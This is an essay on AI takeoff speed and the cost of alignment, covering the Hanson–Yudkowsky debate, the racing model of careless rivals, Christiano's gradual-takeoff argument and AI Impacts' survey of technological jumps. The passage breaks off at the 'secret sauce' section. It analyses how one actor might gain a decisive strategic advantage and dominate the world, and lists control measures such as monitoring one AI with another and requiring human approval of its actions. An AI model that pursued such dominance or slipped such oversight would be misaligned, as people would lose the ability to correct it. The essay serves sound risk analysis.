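# Gradual AI takeoff and the alignment tax: how a fatal delay became a cost that competitors might pay

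## Why was any delay for safety once thought fatal?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all such work, or in "virtually all domains of interest", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom put it (quoted in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*). His 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the field's vocabulary. Researchers call an AI system aligned when it tries to do what its developers or users want it to do. Aligning a system takes extra work and time, and a good deal of writing on AI risk is about what a developer with competitors loses by taking that time.

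In the late 2000s and the 2010s, a common view among people who worried about AI risk was that any delay for safety could be fatal. They thought the first project to build a sufficiently capable AI would control what happened next, so a developer who stopped to make its system safe might lose that position to one who hadn't. Around 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and others began to argue that AI would improve more gradually than the older argument assumed, and that safety was closer to an ongoing burden than a fatal delay.

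### The argument in outline

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a modest influence on the world to an overwhelming one. A developer's lead is how far it is ahead of the next developer, measured in months or in progress. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. Bostrom coined the phrase, and *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his very demanding definition, which requires advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

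With these terms the argument runs as follows:

1. An aligned AI takes longer to build than an unaligned AI of similar ability.
2. The first project to build a very capable AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Less careful rivals are close behind the careful project.
4. Therefore a careful project that takes the extra time comes second and loses everything.

The conclusion follows only if the extra time in the first premise is longer than the lead in the third. People who made the argument tended to think it was, or at least that nobody could count on the lead being longer.

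### Why coming first would decide everything

The case for the second premise rests largely on speed. Bostrom asked how much time would pass between the first machine with human-level general intelligence and the first radically superintelligent one. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, summarized his answer for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 6* (2014). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. (Later writers use "slow" for much quicker transitions than Bostrom did.) Governments would have time to negotiate treaties and try several approaches in turn if the takeoff lasted decades, but if it lasted a few days, people could use only what they had prepared beforehand.

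Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. In his model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). Effort would rise as AI neared human level, because success attracts money and talent. It would rise faster still after what he called the crossover, the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself. Each improvement would then speed up the next, leading to the accelerating progress known as an intelligence explosion.

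Grace gave an example of how far an ordinary organization is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend a couple of minutes a day searching, or about 0.5% of their working hours, the company saves 0.05% of its time and makes its next improvement 0.05% faster than the last, so the feedback takes a very long time to matter. *Superintelligence 6* laid out Bostrom's reasoning in ten steps, and Grace added that she did not think it held. She considered the most controversial step to be the claim that rapid progress before crossover would either turn explosive by itself or bring crossover close.

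Speed matters to the second premise because it determines how much more capable a project's system becomes with a lead of a few months. If capability, on some suitable scale, doubles once a year, a project six months ahead has a system about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's, which is an ordinary commercial advantage. If capability doubles every week, the same six months contain 26 doublings, which make the leader's system about 67 million times as capable, and that could plausibly be decisive.

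In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers used historical cases to debate whether even a large technical gap would let one group dominate the world. One pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men each. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local allies were a large part of the reason they won. The same reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, but someone objected that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace remarked that even if the United States could have done it, a small group inside the country would have struggled to.

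By one estimate in the discussion, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. Christiano answered that even then the team would have only a modest fraction of world output, and that without rapid changes he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A group might dominate by force or theft without first becoming the larger economy, but Christiano thought this too depended on a jump in capability that caught the rest of the world unprepared.

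The first long exchange in this dispute took place in late 2008, in blog posts by the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. ("Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden self-improvement.) Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded system would change without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and judged that Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%. The difference matters because a 10% chance of losing the world is enough to justify spending a career on the problem.

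Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technological landscape. In the first, progress is smooth, and no single competitor takes over even if they all keep their discoveries to themselves. In the second, progress is steeper, and a competitor who hoards discoveries can pull ahead through compound growth, but sharing prevents this. The third has "upward cliffs", where sharing does not help because one competitor can make a further discovery that gives it the option of taking over, even if they had all shared every result until then. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged to the second kind and AI to the third.

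Hanson replied that people can make any big technology look winner-take-all by expecting others to treat it that way. He called the result a "total tech war", and asked how AI differed from earlier technologies, most of which had spread their gains. His main point of disagreement was locality, meaning whether one project could leave all the others far behind. He imagined twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, and thought that even the combined gain of about a millionfold would be far too little for one project to overtake the world. He expected most improvement to come instead from a large body of accumulated content, which developers working to common standards would share.

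The second premise began as a conjecture, because no general-purpose AI yet existed for Hanson or Yudkowsky to examine. Hanson relied on the record of economic growth. Yudkowsky thought that record was a poor guide to minds that could run thousands of times faster than people and redesign themselves. He considered the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence better comparisons.

### Why rivals would be careless

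In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model to show why a developer racing against competitors might not take precautions even if it understood the danger.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

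Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), provided that this is below 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. In the two-team case, the risk rises from one half to two thirds if the teams can see each other's capabilities.

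So the teams in the model need not be reckless by temperament, because each cuts its precautions in response to the others doing the same. But if *e* is zero, meaning that teams do not mind who succeeds, every team chooses complete safety. The carelessness depends on how much coming first matters to the teams, and Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the first AI would be very powerful. Their third premise therefore depends on the second. The model also leaves out time, so it can't be used to estimate how many months a precaution would add.

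### How much longer an aligned system would take

In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, published in February 2017 on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, Yudkowsky (2017) estimated how much time alignment would add to a project. He was writing for people who accepted the orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligence does not automatically bring good goals, but doubted that alignment would slow a project much.

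He compared two projects with the same ideas about AI capabilities and similar computing resources. The first is responsible and hurries where it can, but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The second cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The Arbital proposition is that the first project will normally need at least 50% more serial time than the second, or two years more, whichever is less. Serial time is the time taken by steps that must happen one after another, so hiring more people does not necessarily shorten it.

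The "whichever is less" clause caps the claimed minimum delay at two years. If the careless project needs one year, the careful one needs at least eighteen months. If the careless project needs four years, the careful one needs at least six, and if it needs ten, the careful one needs at least twelve, which is only 20% longer. The 25% threshold is low, since a project that may fail almost three times in four is not cautious by ordinary engineering standards.

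Most of Yudkowsky's supporting examples came from other kinds of engineering. Engineers check a space probe with unusual care because they cannot repair it after launch. Rockets would be far cheaper if explosions were acceptable. NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects through repeated reviews and approvals, at about 100 times the usual cost per line. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, kept its code smaller and vetted each part. He guessed that surgeons need at least 50% longer to operate on people than they would need for equally complex operations on large plants if they were allowed to kill one plant in ten. AI also had a history of underestimated problems. According to one story, computer vision was once assigned to two undergraduates as a summer project.

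He then named specific sources of delay. A careful team could let its AI optimize only those parts of itself that were small and safe enough not to need full understanding, and would have to do by hand what a careless team got from self-improvement. It would have to build tools for transparency and monitoring, perhaps including a second AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first. It could not simply use a huge neural network where the design depended on trust. It could not rent computers from Amazon, since that would mean trusting Amazon with the code and putting the AI in close contact with the internet. People would have to approve major actions, which would limit the system to human speed, and deployment would involve long conversations about what the AI expected each action to cause. When something odd happened, the team would stop to find out why, while a careless team would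 try patches until the program ran again.

Yudkowsky did not insist on this list. He argued more generally that a team without a deep understanding of its system cannot tell in advance which part will nearly fail, as the O-rings did on the Space Shuttle, and so must overbuild the whole system. He expected some important idea to need 500% more work than planned, and he expected any experienced software manager to doubt that safety could add as little as 50% to the development time.

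This argument is persuasive that the extra time is greater than zero, but the figure of 50% has weaker support. Yudkowsky chose it as a minimum for a proposition that readers could vote on, and none of the analogies measures the delay. The NASA figure, for example, is a cost per line of code. Some of the listed precautions also depend on programmers assembling and inspecting the system piece by piece. Finally, the comparison is with a project that cuts *all* corners, but a company that wants customers has its own reasons to make a product reliable. The gap between the careful project and its actual competitors could therefore be much smaller than the one Yudkowsky describes.

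### Six months of lead

Suppose a careful project is six months ahead of a careless one, and whoever finishes first takes everything. If safety work adds five months, the careful project still finishes a month early and loses nothing by the delay. If safety work adds seven months, the careful project finishes a month late and loses everything.

The result changes if several developers share the market and each month of advantage is worth one percentage point of it, even though the lead and both delays stay the same. The five-month delay leaves the careful project one month ahead and the seven-month delay leaves it one month behind, so the two extra months reduce its share by two percentage points. Delay was fatal in the earlier case because the winner was assumed to take everything, and the length of the delay only determined whether the project won.

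No developer knows its lead exactly, which helps to explain why people came to fear *any* delay. Suppose the careful project believes its lead could be anything from zero to twelve months, all equally likely. Each month of safety work then lowers its chance of finishing first by about 8 percentage points, so five months leave it with a chance of about 58%, and seven months with about 42%. The risk rises gradually instead of jumping at a known deadline, but every month of delay increases the chance of losing everything. If safety work adds Yudkowsky's minimum of 50% to development time, a six-month lead is long enough only if the careless path takes less than a year.

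Yudkowsky has come to reject the idea that careful people should race to build up a larger lead. A lead helps only a project that knows how to use the extra time. The website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers the question *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* with a flat no. Its reasons are that present methods do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend, and that learning how to do so would normally take much trial and error, for which this problem leaves no room.

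### Date, speed and continuity

Discussions of takeoff often run together three separate properties: when it starts, how long it lasts, and whether it contains jumps.

The argument depends least on the date when takeoff begins. If the whole takeoff happened twenty years later, everyone would have more time to prepare, and the competitors might well be different, but a developer with a six-month lead would still fall behind if it delayed seven months for safety. Someone can expect AGI to arrive very late and still expect the rest of the takeoff to last only a week.

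Bostrom's three categories measure the speed of takeoff, which determines how much a lead is worth but not who benefits. In 2008 Hanson expected that the emulation of human brains on computers, which he thought was two to six decades away, would come before hand-coded AI. He guessed that the economy might then double every week to month, which would be extraordinarily fast by any historical standard. Hanson nevertheless doubted that a single project would capture most of the gains, because he expected the growth to be spread across a sector of firms using each other's work.

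In a continuous takeoff, slightly weaker systems with nearly as much effect precede each advance. A discontinuity is an advance well above the past trend, and researchers measure it by how many years of earlier progress it equals. If the leading project makes such a jump, even a one-week lead can be decisive. Continuity removes that danger but does not guarantee a close race. The 26 weekly doublings in the earlier example involve no jump, yet they leave the rival 67 million times behind. A delay of a few months is survivable only if progress has no large jumps and is slow enough, relative to the gaps between developers, that the runner-up's system is nearly as good as the leader's.

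## Why did Christiano and Grace expect AI progress to be gradual?

On 24 February 2018, Christiano and Grace each published a case for expecting AI to improve without a large jump on the way to AGI. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) remarked that Christiano "had basically the same idea at the same time". Her post introduced a longer analysis by AI Impacts, a research group she co-founded. If she and Christiano were right, other people would already have systems nearly as good when the first project built a very capable AI, and that project would be much less likely to lose everything by spending a few extra months on safety.

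### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI itself. He also argued that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, producing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.

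Together, the claims imply that a system's power depends a good deal on what else exists when it arrives. Christiano thought that even a crude forerunner of AGI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018. But by the time anyone could build one, its owner would be competing with companies and governments that were already using forerunners only a little cruder.

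Few people would dispute that worse versions usually come first, but the claim about their effects is more contentious. Christiano supported the second claim by arguing that developers want to make AI useful and have to trade off qualities such as generality, speed and cost. If generality is very valuable, they will accept a slow and expensive system to get some of it early. So general AI should first appear in a poor form and then improve as developers find slightly better combinations of these qualities. Christiano also expected people to see AGI coming and invest heavily in it, which would leave few large, easy improvements for a single project to stumble on.

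This argument does not depend on Hanson's view that most improvement would come from accumulated content. Christiano disagreed with many details of Hanson's case and thought they distracted from the stronger point that a developer who could profit from a powerful system could also profit from a weaker one.

Christiano thought the argument had a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He said he would be fairly well persuaded of a fast takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as the case that nuclear weapons would be a sudden advance. He had not found any that strong, though he thought the best was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees.

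### Why a "slow" takeoff means more change sooner

Christiano argued for a "slow takeoff", which, despite its name, meant that AI would have "a larger impact on the world, sooner". In the fast scenario he was arguing against, weaker systems have modest effects until the first real AGI arrives, and world economic growth then jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at 30%. In the slow scenario, growth reaches 30% first, so the world is already changing very quickly before anyone has a superintelligence.

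In September 2021 Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He objected to the word "sooner", because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects to come later, counting from today, than people who expect a fast one. Christiano's statement is true if superintelligence arrives on the same date in both scenarios. If that date is 2040, a slow takeoff brings large effects in the 2030s and a fast takeoff does not. But someone who expects a fast takeoff in 2030 and someone who expects a slow one ending in 2045 may well disagree about which brings large effects first.

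Christiano thought this process would take only a few years. People would see that AI was going to transform the world, and policymakers would have some time to respond but could easily fail if they had not prepared.

Like Yudkowsky, Christiano expected an intelligence explosion. But he thought an AI mediocre at improving itself would come before one that was great at it, so he expected the acceleration to start earlier and more weakly than Yudkowsky did.

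Growth can be both gradual and explosive. Suppose, for example, that world output doubles in eight years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings then take 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, then six months, and so on. No step is much larger than the last, but the infinite series adds up to only 16 years. Physical limits would eventually stop this acceleration, but long before then the economy would be doubling every few weeks.

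### Four years before one

Christiano proposed a test to make the disagreement precise. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, he expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

For output to double in *T* years, it must grow by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 each year. World output has recently grown at close to 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in eight years requires growth of about 9% a year, in four years about 19%, in two years about 41%, and in one year 100%. Even the "slow" scenario therefore includes four years in which the world economy grows about six times as fast as now.

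The word "complete" means that the four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval starts. Without this requirement, the test would be trivial, because if output doubles within one year and does not fall, it also at least doubles over any four-year period containing that year.

If annual growth is 10%, 15%, 25% and 40%, and output then doubles in the fifth year, the takeoff is slow, because output more than doubled over the first four years. If growth is instead 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% before the one-year doubling, output rises by only 94% in the first four years, and the takeoff counts as fast. Most people living through either sequence would notice little difference. The test is convenient for settling bets, but crossing its threshold does not mean the world has fundamentally changed.

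AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies the same test to historical estimates of world output. It looks for any period in which output doubled without having previously doubled within four times as many years, and finds two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand years. It also seems to have doubled in the six thousand years before that, with no earlier doubling in as few as 24,000.

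By this measure, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff, which supports Christiano's expectation, but only modestly. Estimates of world output in prehistory are sparse, and the older exception coincides with the beginning of agriculture, one of the few past events as large as the change people expect from AI.

The test also measures the whole economy, so it does not show how far apart the leading developers are. World output could double smoothly over four years while one company produced most of the increase.

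### Someone could have profited from half as much

Christiano's argument about investment connects gradual progress more directly to the leading project's position. He was responding to the worry that a developer might go from having nothing to having an enormous workforce almost overnight. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that finishes training the first AGI might have enough computers to run a vast number of copies.

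Christiano replied that someone else would have trained a slightly worse system first. Suppose a project can raise $*X* to train an AGI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise $*X*/2 and train an AGI that could "merely radically transform the world", because that developer would have made enormous profits for six months before the better system appeared.

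The profits could justify the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that *X* is $10 billion and world output is $100 trillion a year. If the cheaper system added 1% to world output, it would produce an extra $500 billion in six months. Its developer would recover the $5 billion by keeping one hundredth of that. An investor would pass up this opportunity only if they were unaware of it or very pessimistic about the system.

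The calculation assumes that half the money buys a system with a substantial part of the effect, which is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky accepted that if the technology, the resulting intelligence and the effect on the world all improve smoothly, someone should be able to make a lot of money from a more primitive version, but he did not accept that all three would. He also doubted that regulators would let a weaker AI transform much of the economy in time. The investment argument therefore explains why investors would probably not leave a large gap between one system and the next if they could profitably fill it, but it does not independently prove that progress will be gradual.

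A similar answer applies to the fear that AGI will spread suddenly because software is easy to copy. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which Grace introduced in 2018, uses the example of a new audio player. Its maker can put it on many computers at almost no cost, but it replaces players that are only slightly worse, and many people are in no hurry to switch. Easy copying can magnify a jump in quality that has already happened, but it is hard to see how it could create one.

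### Why the things people pay for might improve smoothly

A technology can improve steadily on a technical measure while its usefulness changes suddenly. Boats may improve a little every year, but at some point they can reach the next island. If AI has a threshold like this, a small technical lead could bring a very large practical advantage.

AI Impacts answered with an economic argument about guns. In its example, existing guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun firing at just over 500 would be a hundred times more useful than one firing just below 500. Manufacturers who know this will not wait for ordinary progress to reach 500. They will pay for a difficult and expensive design as soon as its cost falls to a little under a hundred times that of the old one. Bullet speed then jumps, but value for money does not jump comparably, because the better gun is also much more expensive.

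AI Impacts described this as a theoretical argument and did not know how well history supported it. It depends on manufacturers knowing where the threshold is and being able to cross it early by spending more. Nuclear weapons fit it only in part. They were a huge jump in explosive power for a given weight, but not clearly for a given cost. But by the time physicists recognized that such weapons were possible, it was already well worth trying to build them on a huge scale, so nobody had spent the preceding decades gradually closing the gap.

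In the same analysis, AI Impacts considered whether AGI could "start high" by doing something no earlier technology did at all. The width of aeroplanes, for example, started at 40 feet rather than growing from the size of an atom. AI Impacts argued that properties that start high are usually unimportant. It reasoned that a new property that let AGI revolutionize the economy would also cause a jump in something people already measured, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and that jumps in such broad measures seemed rare.

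### How rare are large jumps?

AI Impacts measured jumps in years of earlier progress to compare very different technologies. Suppose a technology has been improving by 2 units a year and the latest record is 600. Five years later, a new design reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the researchers would count a discontinuity of 95 years.

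In 2018, AI Impacts judged that jumps of more than about ten years' progress were rare in measures that people care about, and had verified only about five. The group did not count cases in which something went from zero to one, such as the number of scooters of a particular brand on the day its factory opened. It reviewed eleven reasons why AGI might be an exception to the low base rate and found none convincing, but called the matter an open question. Grace likewise wrote that she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the subject disagreed with her.

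The analysis explains why the base rate matters to safety strategy. AI progress would "arguably" need a large discontinuity for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, or for there to be a single important moment of deployment, so the case for planning around those outcomes depends on how likely such a discontinuity is. The word "arguably" is needed because very fast growth can have the same result, as in the earlier example of weekly doublings. Grace thought a small group could take over the world without a sudden jump in anything, but that this was less likely.

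By April 2020, the group had collected many more cases. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. The researchers called a jump large if it equalled at least a century of earlier progress, and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and another five produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 events departed from the researchers' best guess by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too noisy or sparse for this to be remarkable.

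The ten events are listed below. Their sizes come mostly from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated as it worked.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
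| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, late 1950s | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
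| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Grace concluded that discontinuities were "more common than I thought previously", though still not very common. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. The average trend had about one such jump per thousand years, but these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress.

At one large jump per thousand years, a given trend has about a 2% chance of a jump in the next 20 years. But AGI is a level of ability, not a particular year, so the 14% figure is a better guide to whether a trend will pass that level during a large jump.

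Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and they treated their results as a loose upper limit. A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* had looked at 50 technologies, in what they thought was a random enough sample, and said big discontinuities were much more common than the 5% mentioned there. They later marked one of their examples, the printing press, as probably wrong. Estimates of how often jumps happen evidently depend a good deal on which technologies people choose and what they count as a jump.

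### What kinds of progress jump

Many of the large jumps came in features that were not the technology's main purpose. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it carried a small payload and could hit only a target the size of a city. The German army wanted to frighten Parisians more than to destroy Paris. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

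Grace found this pattern across the whole collection. The 16 trends that tracked features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, including the less robust ones. The other 22 averaged 0.7. Only three trends measured something like overall value after costs, and none of them contained a discontinuity, as we would expect from the argument about guns. But three trends are very few, and these were particularly hard to measure.

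An invention can be very important without being far ahead of its predecessors. The researchers found no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, since earlier treatments had already improved a great deal. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was at most a moderate discontinuity, and the record is unreliable.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual progress can produce a sudden result. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not compete with ocean liners until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the transatlantic speed record reflected more than a decade of ordinary improvement in aircraft all at once. Someone tracking aircraft speed and range separately could have predicted the jump. Grace thought the same was true of the intercontinental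 missile, which has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent at all.

This matters for AI because a system may need several abilities before it can do a job without human help. If all but one of them improve early, adding the last can produce a large practical gain. AI Impacts replied to a version of this worry that people can usually fill in for the missing ability. For instance, drivers used computers to navigate long before computers could drive. But people cannot fill in for every ability, since a human driver cannot react as fast as a computer.

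Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. In 15 of the 38 trends, progress sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in 14 of those at least one sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace described this pattern as a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds for AI, a developer that makes a jump may also be the first to move to a faster rate of improvement, so rivals could take longer to catch up than they would expect from the old rate.

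Only two of the trends concerned AI. Chess ratings never jumped ten or more years ahead of the trend between 1984 and 2018, and the most noticeable point, in 2008, was four years ahead. AlexNet, the neural network that greatly reduced errors in a 2012 image-recognition contest, was also only a few years ahead, although the researchers could compare it with just two years of earlier results.

Measuring jumps in years of progress can miss the ones that decide a race. A tenfold improvement is worth about 116 years of progress if a technology has been improving by 2% a year, but only a little over three years if it has been doubling annually. The researchers would call the first jump large and would not count the second at all, yet a three-year jump would completely reorder a race in which the leader was six months ahead. The survey is therefore good evidence against a single project leaping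 a century ahead of the world, but much weaker evidence that close competitors will stay close, because it doesn't record the smaller jumps that could separate them.

### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

People who argue about jumps in AI progress may have different moments in mind. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave separate names to two possibilities that earlier writers often discussed together. "Sudden emergence" is a jump from AI systems of little consequence to AGI. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* describes this as "a discontinuity to (rather than from) AGI". "Explosive aftermath" is a very rapid increase in capability once AGI exists.

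Either could happen without the other. Suppose a laboratory unexpectedly builds an AGI while other AI systems are weak, but improving it further takes decades. People would have little warning, but they would have years to study the system, and rivals would have years to copy it. Suppose instead that AGI develops over a decade from a series of slightly weaker systems, then improves a thousandfold in a month. People would have plenty of warning and experience, but almost no time to correct a mistake once the rapid improvement began.

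Christiano argued mainly against the idea that powerful AI would emerge suddenly. He expected weaker systems to transform the world before an intelligence explosion. If so, a developer could lose six months to safety work early in the takeoff and still have a system close to the leader's. The same delay would leave it much further behind later on, when six months might contain several doublings.

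## What are the main objections to gradual progress, and how well are they answered?

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied to *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage and then argued with Christiano directly. They continued the following week with Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), so an objection can be partly right without overturning his view.

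### Chimpanzees and humans

Humans and chimpanzees diverged about seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Their brains are still similar, but only humans have built power stations and spacecraft. Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" and less than 10% of their environmental impact. If AI develops in the same way, most of its practical effect could come from the last small improvement, and the second-place developer's system would have far less effect despite being almost as advanced.

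Alexander converted the seven million years to an equivalent span of AI research. They are 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, and 1.4% of the time since AI research began in the mid-1950s is about one year. He called the comparison forced. But a chimpanzee-level AI probably could not double world output, so going from there to human level in a year would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

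Christiano replied that natural selection was not favouring the abilities that later made humans so powerful, because it does not select for skills that will matter only many generations later. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even though the group gains a great deal. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology or culture could therefore go unused for millions of years. AI developers are paid for usefulness, so they should find such changes early. Alexander compared the chimpanzee to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap once it set one up, but few companies that care about profit would make that mistake.

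AI Impacts gave a similar reply and added that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and other ways of sharing innovations. It thought the human advantage over earlier hominids was much less clear in what evolution did select for, which was the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially.

Yudkowsky replied that it doesn't much matter why evolution missed the change for so long. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, and the genes it added to our ancestors had to help with tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting neighbours. The resulting brain could also do nuclear physics. He concluded that there must be designs for which a small change greatly increases general ability, and that AI researchers might come across one. He granted that progress should look "at least somewhat different" when people are aiming for generality, but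 thought Christiano had given no specific reason to expect it to be smooth.

In the second conversation, Christiano guessed that the small change had been mostly a larger brain with more neurons, continuing a trend already under way in primates. Yudkowsky objected that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, and that large dinosaurs could have supported bigger brains more easily than hominids could. If size were enough, he thought, some other animal would have become intelligent long before. Cotra pointed out that this was an argument for better brain design at some point between dinosaurs and humans, not between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require a major innovation in that last step. *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* discusses another possibility, that birds and primates gained better "hardware" rather than better "software".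 In it, Carl Shulman cited the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's finding that the number of neurons does not increase with brain mass at the same rate in all animals.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply in detail. He thought it 50% likely that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only 30% likely that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. One commenter suspected that Ngo had been too quick to treat the question about animals as decisive. The commenter reasoned that some fairly simple set of changes must have turned an ape into a human, so more depends on whether developers would miss a similar change.

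Ngo also considered why other animals have so little culture. He gave a 45% probability to the explanation that best fits Christiano's reply, that selection did not directly favour cultural skills. One obstacle is that language needs both a speaker and a listener who trusts the speaker. But Ngo noted that many kinds of altruism have overcome similar obstacles by starting among relatives.

He gave another 40% to the idea that culture is not very useful until a species is already good at other things. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first mistake comes on average at the tenth copy. At 95% it comes at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. Steady improvement in copying would therefore make culture suddenly much more valuable. He gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for animals without the right prerequisites. Ngo thought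 both explanations, which total 55%, would be evidence for rapid gains in AI, because an AI might also become much more useful once it had the prerequisites.

He doubted that developers would reliably do better than evolution. He asked whether we would have predicted, before anyone had seen culture, that it would be so valuable to chimpanzees. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in *Perceptrons*. Modern developers also do not design most of a neural network by hand. They choose a training task, and an automatic process adjusts the network until it does well. If they cannot specify the ability they want, they may train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the ability appears as a by-product, as many useful abilities did in the language model GPT-3. In that case, the training process could miss things for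 the same reasons evolution did.

I think this is the most serious problem for Christiano's reply, because it applies even to developers who care only about usefulness. But the chimpanzee case is a single example. It shows that a small change can have an enormous effect, but we can't use it to predict how often developers will overlook such a change until late. Ngo called Christiano's argument plausible but "far from fully convincing", and said that writing the critique had moved him only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

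### A missing insight

People who expect a jump often think that AI lacks some key idea, which the debaters called the "secret sauce", and that whoever finds it first could leap ahead of everyone else. *Takeoff speeds* asked for historical examples, and Yudkowsky offered fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players in 2016.

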